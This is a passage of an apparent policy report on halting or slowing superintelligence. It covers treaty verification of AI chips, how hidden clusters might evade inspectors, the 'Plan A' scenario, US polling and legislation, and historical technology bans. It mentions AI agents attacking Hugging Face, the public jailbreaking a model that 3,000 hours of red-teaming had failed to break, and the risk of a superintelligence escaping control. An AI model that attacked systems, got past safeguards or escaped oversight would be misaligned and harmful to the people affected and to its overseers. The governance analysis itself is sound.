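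Large clusters are hard to hide even without records. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat. A cluster of 1,000 needs only 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out at an ordinary factory. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think it could be quite difficult to find fewer than 100.

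Satellites also can't see inside buildings. A country could hide chips in an aluminum smelter, which already uses a great deal of power, so inspectors would have to visit the smelters.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to make sure the chips are used for permitted inference (running a finished model) and not for forbidden training. One simple method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data for training than for inference, so slow connections make large training runs impractical.

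Inspectors could also audit the computation done in a data center. The owner would declare which programs it ran and on what data. Inspectors would rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. Power meters would give an independent estimate of the chips' total computation, and the declared computation would have to add up to that amount.

The estimate will never be exact. If the meters in a data center with 100,000 chips are accurate to within 5%, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips could pass the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about six days. Slow cables or a direct check on the data passing between chips could prevent this.

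Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and the weaknesses of each:

| Layer | What it does | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Tampering by the chip's owner or an untrustworthy supplier |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Disguised work, until engineers have developed and tested better devices |
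| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work adds up | Violations smaller than the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Look for violations through spying, hacking and intercepted messages | Well-kept secrets; other countries may also distrust the findings |

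Several imperfect layers can work well together. If each of the six had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. They wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a government that picked a small, loyal team would weaken both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

The last three layers could start soon because they need little new technology, but the first three need more development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concluded that countries could verify the use of data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. It was much less hopeful about verifying AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Amodo, an engineering firm, describes early prototypes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a system that reruns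 declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips, and the start-up Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its equipment. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, these devices may come too late for a treaty that lets training continue under supervision. A complete stop is easier to check because inspectors don't need new technology to confirm that a data center is switched off. Governments could therefore shut down the chips they can't yet monitor and turn them back on later.

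### What a hidden cluster could do

Suppose one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100 in a large training run. A country hides 10,000 of them and wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, somewhat more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. This would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

With 1,000 chips it would take about eight years. If inspectors can find clusters of 10,000 but not clusters of 1,000, the treaty seems fairly safe.

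But better training methods keep cutting the number of operations needed, about sixfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate or threefold by the older estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The time that 1,000 chips need to match the capability of today's 10²⁶ operations then shrinks quickly:

| Training begins | Methods improve sixfold a year | Methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 years | 8 years |
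| After 1 year | 16 months | 2.6 years |
| After 2 years | 80 days | 11 months |
| After 3 years | 13 days | 3.5 months |

If methods improve sixfold a year, a country cheating on the treaty would do best to wait a year and a half and then train for seven months, which would give it the model about two years from now. If methods stopped improving, training would take the full eight years.

The table's figures hold only if the hidden team can use every new method and the methods work equally well on small clusters. Some methods seem to help mainly in very large training runs, which would slow the decline. Even so, a limit on compute alone gets weaker every year. The draft's 16-chip threshold has the same problem. To keep the same level of safety while methods improved threefold a year, governments would have to lower the threshold to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip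 after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they see no other way to keep the compute limit effective over time. Their draft treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across many small sites, and more powerful AI chips. Countries would have to prohibit the most dangerous work, including teaching and publishing it, and monitor the rest. Researchers could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery.

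Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier models. A determined intelligence service could track that many people.

A treaty would have more trouble keeping track of ideas. A few people with ordinary computers might find a new training method. Tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. A single breakthrough can also matter a great deal. The transformer cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

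AI now does some of the research. When Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty in 2025, they thought existing models probably couldn't advance AI much just by running. METR's assessment of Anthropic a year later suggests they now can. A company could therefore claim to be serving customers while its models looked for better training methods. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine what models were working on, which is more intrusive than checking for training runs. Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring might become impossible if AI gets much better before a treaty takes effect.

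### Plan A

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite approach to research. In July 2026 it published a scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A," in which the United States makes wise decisions and other countries behave realistically. According to the announcement, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

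In the scenario, the United States and China declare their chips and stop all training while they negotiate. They then let training resume in data centers that both can inspect, and they raise the limit on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as good as the top human experts and use it to work out how to control something smarter.

Plan A would require companies to publish their training methods, but not the models themselves. Everyone could then see what the others are doing, and outsiders could check whether a company has trained its AI to favor its owners. But people running a hidden project could read the methods too, so Plan A also tries to slow the discovery of new methods and make progress depend mainly on additional chips, which can't be downloaded.

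Both plans assume some cheating but differ on how dangerous it would be. In Plan A, the hidden project has chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, while the open projects use the equivalent of about 100 million for research. At the rate in the worked example, the hidden project could perform 10²⁶ operations in six days. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are not too worried because the open projects would be far ahead of it. Under a halt, no open project would be advancing, so a hidden one could become the most advanced in the world. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the absolute number of hidden chips and want to find nearly all of them.

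Building so many chips means that if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more compute than before. To prevent this, Plan A would put each country's new data centers within its rival's reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks the build-up makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious threat, verification is reliable, and this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" is reliable too. The last condition is the hardest to believe, because it requires governments to put their most valuable industrial assets where a rival can take them.

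Critics have also questioned the politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lets both countries see what is happening but doesn't say how they would decide what to do about it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead protected the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment, and better inspections can't resolve that disagreement.

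Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if it did happen, he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15%.

### Aguirre's gates

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence while continuing to develop AI tools. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. He would also limit any AI system to 10²⁰ operations a second and make developers strictly liable for harm from AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence.

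The limit on speed addresses a weakness of training limits. A developer can often get better results from the same model, without more training, by running it longer or running many copies. The training ceiling also now looks much too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than a tenth of the ceiling, and if the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, a company could build a superhuman AI researcher without reaching it.

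Aguirre's plan would begin before there is a treaty. In his example, the United States tells its companies to pause and warns that it will lift the pause if other countries don't follow. An international agency would come later, and advanced chips would eventually need permission from both the agency and the host country to keep working. Kokotajlo now also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress.

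### When the limits would end

Countries would be more willing to accept a treaty if they knew how it might end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible conditions for raising a compute limit. A good condition would accurately show whether AI had become safe to develop, be easy to verify, and leave governments some freedom to change their minds. It would also help if similar conditions had worked in earlier treaties.

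These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the wait preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might disagree with it. A period without serious AI accidents would be only weak evidence that stronger AI was safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the treaty in force could cause one.

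Technical tests can also mislead. In a case Finke describes, people attacked an AI system for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising it. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after an extraordinary event with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because no frontier data center has been built in less time, so members could respond if an outsider began building one.

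Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date. They would consider lifting the restrictions after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and had reached a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Both the United States and China would have to agree to any change, so the restrictions would stay until the more cautious of the two agreed to lift them. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to race could end the limit by refusing to agree to either the conditions or an extension.

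According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues think even a well-run halt with no end date would plausibly break down within a decade or so. This is their main reason for using the time a treaty provides to build better AI under supervision. They still consider a halt, which they call Plan S, a serious alternative. It would be the better choice if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to help with safety.

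### Surveillance, power and lost benefits

Even a treaty that worked would have drawbacks. Its inspectors could steal trade or military secrets, and its rules could give governments an excuse to watch their citizens. Baker and colleagues would verify only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exclude home computers and most universities. They also want methods that confirm compliance without revealing the underlying data. The limit of 16 H100s would cover many more organizations, and tracking the careers of thousands of scientists would be even more intrusive.

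Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research and inspect private facilities. They also argue that without controls on research, the chip inspections would spread to ordinary computers. This defense is reasonable, but people would have to accept censorship of one science to avoid surveillance of everyone.

Some critics fear that a treaty would concentrate power. The United States and China would control the Executive Council, and might be able to switch off other countries' chips remotely. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect smaller countries only if some of those parties came from outside the United States and China.

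The harm from a halt that would grow most over time is losing whatever better AI could have done. People could still use today's models, and Kokotajlo thinks these alone would change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. But a strict halt might delay cures for diseases. Astral Codex Ten adds that advanced AI might help prevent other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As researchers make AI safer, the benefit of waiting shrinks while those dangers continue, so on this view further delay eventually does more harm than good, and the right delay is decades at most.

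The benefits and drawbacks of a halt also depend on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If it were due in 2027, even a treaty that collapsed after ten years would have given people a decade to prepare. If it weren't due until the 2050s, most of the same treaty's drawbacks would come long before the danger, and the treaty might collapse before anyone needed it.

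## Voters, legislatures and courts

President Trump opposes a slowdown, but American voters, state legislatures and courts can put pressure on AI companies without his support, and voters can elect someone who disagrees with him. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so this pressure falls mainly on the American side of the race.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, 64% said so, including majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%). Only 8% thought it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

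Support for stopping AI depends much more on how the question is asked. In 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found 67% in favor of a pause, but its question mentioned that "some experts" had proposed one, which may have raised the figure. A year later, a Politico poll also offered the option of continuing for the sake of AI's benefits, and 48% chose a pause, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

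The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest test because it asked people to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's easily beat no regulation but lost badly to mandatory safety standards. The table also includes a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, reported in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), and one from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

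| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Pause work on AI that outperforms people at most tasks until regulation is stronger? | 67% for, 16% against |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
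| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Is AI now advanced enough that development should pause? | 48% agree |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults | Which of four speeds should AI companies choose? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

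A ban is popular as an alternative to doing nothing, but most people would rather have safety rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it. Yet 82% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. If nobody can show that, such a rule amounts to a ban. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in polls, so the 82% is probably too high, but it suggests that many voters would accept a ban in the form of a safety standard.

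Mentioning China lowers support for a slowdown, although it's hard to tell by how much because these polls didn't test the same question with and without the mention of China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of Politico's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority still preferred stricter rules when told that China might take the lead. Stricter rules are a milder proposal than a slowdown, which could explain the difference.

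The general prospect of slower progress seems to put off few people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults rated human control of AI as an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

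Politicians can ignore an opinion that doesn't change votes. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trust neither. A voter who wants a slowdown therefore has no obvious party to vote for. Many also doubt that a slowdown would work. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly two-thirds of adults wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, but a majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway. That expectation may discourage some supporters of a pause from campaigning for one.

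### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably." This goes further than the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause.

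Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Prince Harry's wife, Meghan, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The total has since reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

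The statement has no legal force, and it leaves open who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus or the public had agreed. It is useful mainly as evidence that opposition to superintelligence isn't confined to one political party, so a politician who took up the cause would have allies on both the left and the right.

### What the laws limit

No law in force in the United States or the European Union limits how capable an AI can be. Most AI laws there require developers to test their models or disclose information about them.

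| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it limit capability? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | No, but regulators can order a model off the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, mainly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, mainly disclosure |
| Trump's executive order of June 2026 | In force | No, government review of new models is voluntary |
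| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed in 2025 | It could block a release but sets no cap |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed in September 2026 | Yes |

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the law presumes to pose a "systemic risk." Their developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The act mostly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer could train a much stronger one in the United States and use it there for research.

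California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, so the law may not cover them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

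The federal government has tried to override even these modest laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI, and the advocacy group Public Citizen found in a memo (2026) that half of Republicans opposed a moratorium on state rules.

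The boldest proposal in Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the official summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with the "corporate death penalty"
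- make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The first part of this definition is broad enough to cover AGI and perhaps some of today's models, which already outperform people in mathematics and programming. A broad definition makes the ban harder to evade, but it would also cover products that millions of people use and give opponents an easy argument against the bill.

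Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026). Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters supported the bill in a Data for Progress poll. The poll didn't offer safety standards as an alternative, so it probably overstates how many people would prefer a ban.

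The Democrats won November's midterm elections, which improves the chances of some regulation. But until January 2029 any bill will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive before then, in 2027.

### Ballots against data centers

Local voters have had more success. On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

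The results fit earlier polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found 49% against new data centers in their area and 21% in favor. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults that March, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) lists electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) as the opponents' most common reasons.

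These are objections to having a data center nearby, and a company can answer them by paying for its own power or building elsewhere. The United States has more than 3,000 counties and about 19,000 towns and cities, many of which would welcome the tax revenue. Companies can also build abroad, since where a model is trained doesn't affect its capability. OpenAI, for example, is involved in a large site in the United Arab Emirates.

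Moving still takes time, particularly when a new site has to wait years for a power connection. If local opposition left a developer with a fifth less research compute than planned, AI would advance at 0.8^0.45, or about 90%, of its former speed, according to Tadepalli's model of research compute. Over ten years, this would delay progress by about a year. Over the year before a system due in late 2027, the delay would be five or six weeks, and less in practice, because developers already have the chips they will use in 2027.

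Support for local bans also weakens when voters are offered a data center with safeguards. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% favored banning local data centers if the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did if the data center came with safety standards and job protections.

### What a lawsuit can do

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If the state wins, every developer will have to allow for the cost of similar suits.

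That would make safeguards more attractive. Suppose better containment costs a company $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion judgment from 3% to 1%. The containment would save an expected $1 billion a year, so the company should pay for it. Giving up frontier research would remove the remaining 1% risk and save an expected $500 million more a year, but a company such as Anthropic, with almost $70 billion in annual revenue, would lose far more than that. Liability therefore pushes companies to build more carefully, and it slows them only to the extent that the precautions take time.

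A judge can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. An order to suspend a certain kind of test could take effect long before any trial over damages ended. But it would bind only the company in court. A judge would also normally tailor it to the harm the state had proved, and training a more capable model is not itself illegal.

Lawsuits can also discourage a slowdown. In two current suits, a state accuses OpenAI of taking too little care, and consumers accuse it of illegally agreeing with its rivals to slow down. The safest response to both is to spend more on security and keep developing AI without coordinating with rivals, which would do little to delay superintelligence.

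Aguirre wants governments to go beyond damages. In September he called on every country to license AI systems before companies develop them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market. Barring companies is the strongest measure available to countries without frontier developers of their own. The EU, for example, can't stop a training run in Texas, but it could make the resulting model less profitable.

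### Money, jobs and national security

The AI industry has a lot of money to fight restrictions. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Companies spend about that much on data centers every hour, or $800 billion a year. The industry isn't united, since Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side, but the industry's opponents have less to spend.

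Concern about jobs creates both support for and opposition to restricting AI. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (CBS News, 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023, but estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend, as Fortune reported in December. Construction workers and their unions know which jobs they would lose under a moratorium, so they are easier to organize than people who might lose their jobs to AI in a few years.

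The national security argument has worked better on politicians than on the public. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it as part of a long campaign by AI companies that benefit from the idea of a race. The argument may still be right, and voters don't dismiss it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72% of 2,000 people rated American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 for importance. But in a Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*

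 report on a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, and only two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

Garekar reports that congressional leaders say something should be done but have no firm plans, and that major legislation looks unlikely before a serious incident. After such an incident, politicians would not have to persuade the public, because most voters already want AI to slow down. If they had a bill ready, they could pass it within weeks. A law written in a hurry might cover only the kind of accident that had just happened.

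## Technologies that were halted or held back

Scientists and governments have held back several valuable technologies, although legislators who propose a ban on superintelligence will hear that nobody has ever stopped one. It is harder to say whether any of those technologies was as valuable as superintelligence might be. Barnett and colleagues, who made the determinist case, accept that societies can give up a technology when something else does the job about as well, and in several of the best-known cases there was such an alternative.

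### Genetic engineering, cloning and edited babies

By 1973 biologists could insert foreign genes into bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that might produce antibiotic-resistant or cancer-causing bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the danger proved smaller than feared.

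The moratorium lasted seven months, and its organizers never meant it to be permanent. It was also easy to arrange because the leading scientists knew one another, most depended on public grants, and no company was yet selling a product.

Restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. After Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, dozens of countries banned using the method to make a baby. The United States has no federal ban, but doctors there disapprove of the idea and demand is low. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and infertile couples have safer options.

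The rule against editing human embryos that will become children has failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By the end of 2025 nobody was publicly known to have repeated the experiment, although American start-ups had begun raising money to study embryo editing.

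The ban on gene-edited babies could survive one violation because the harm was limited to a few children. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a ban on superintelligence that worked equally well would not be enough.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

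President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. Germs are unreliable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The convention remains in force and no country openly claims to have biological weapons, but the Soviet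 Union violated it for almost 20 years without serious consequences.

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for superintelligence because governments thought the weapons could decide a war. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs under the Baruch Plan, but only after an international authority controlled everyone else's nuclear work. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the lesson that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could object to a freeze on AI development for the same reason.

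Later agreements were more modest. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but continued testing underground. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, although North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the other members promise not to build any and accept inspections. Finke thinks they accepted these unusually intrusive inspections because they believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at a third or more. He also feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today only nine do. In Verfassungsblog's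 *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs.

Several of the countries that chose not to build nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, were under American protection, which gave them some of the security their own bombs would have provided. Countries without frontier AI developers might accept a similar bargain if a leading power shared the benefits of its AI and promised to defend them. But nobody could have offered the United States or the Soviet Union a substitute for its own arsenal.

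Nuclear powers can also abandon their agreements. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned treaties, on intermediate-range missiles, surveillance flights and conventional forces in Europe. In 2023 Russia stopped taking part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals.

### Ozone and nuclear power

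Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which they soon strengthened into a complete phase-out. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs for nearly all uses by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

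The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined. It also helped that manufacturers could sell replacements. When somebody in eastern China began making a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air, and emissions fell after they published their findings. No other agreement has removed a valuable product from the world economy so completely, though people had to give up only the chemicals, not refrigeration.

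Several countries have held back civil nuclear power separately, without a treaty. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates American resistance to 1964, when opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors closed in 1990. Germany decided on a phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut its last three reactors in 2023. Elsewhere, much of the restraint came from regulation. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight.

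France kept getting most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, so the technology survived. Countries that gave up nuclear power can also return to it. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 to do so, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island for its data centers.

### How superintelligence compares

| Technology | Military or economic value | Actors able to build it | Visibility of cheating | Substitutes | Agreement on the harm |
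|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Large, but years away | Dozens of laboratories | Low | None, but the wait was short | Experts agreed that the risk was unknown |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Small so far | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until someone announces a birth | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Broad |
| Biological weapons | Moderate and unreliable | Dozens of countries | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very broad |
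| Nuclear weapons | Decisive | Dozens of countries | High for tests, lower for secret plants | An ally's protection, but none for the superpowers | Broad on nuclear war, disputed on owning bombs |
| CFCs | Moderate | A limited number of manufacturers | High, since scientists can measure them in the air | Good and affordable | Broad after 1985 |
| Civil nuclear power | Large | Dozens of countries | High | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Disputed |
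| Superintelligence | Possibly decisive in both war and business | About nine developers, more as costs fall | High for large data centers, low for research | Weaker or narrower AI, for some purposes | Disputed |

Superintelligence is clearly easier to restrain than most of these technologies in one respect, because few developers can build it today. In its value and the availability of substitutes, it is most like nuclear weapons, where the leading powers showed the least restraint. Research on better training methods is about as easy to hide as the Soviet germ program was.

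Of the conditions that helped halt other technologies, agreement on the harm is the one most likely to emerge for AI. Chemical companies and some governments resisted controls on CFCs until the evidence became hard to dispute. An AI disaster could similarly weaken resistance to controls on AI. But people had decades to act on the ozone hole, and they might not have that long if a superintelligence escaped control.

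Delays are common in these cases, and partial restraint is clearly possible. It is much rarer for a country to permanently forgo a technology of decisive military value. South Africa comes closest, but it was a single country giving up a small nuclear arsenal as the threats around it faded. There is no clear case in which all the countries able to build a weapon they expected to be decisive agreed not to build it and kept that agreement.

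### Why rivals rarely accept inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating can also see other military secrets, so countries refuse to let them in. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a country could prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

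In their model, one country might secretly arm and the other watches it. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, a deal can deter secret arming when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

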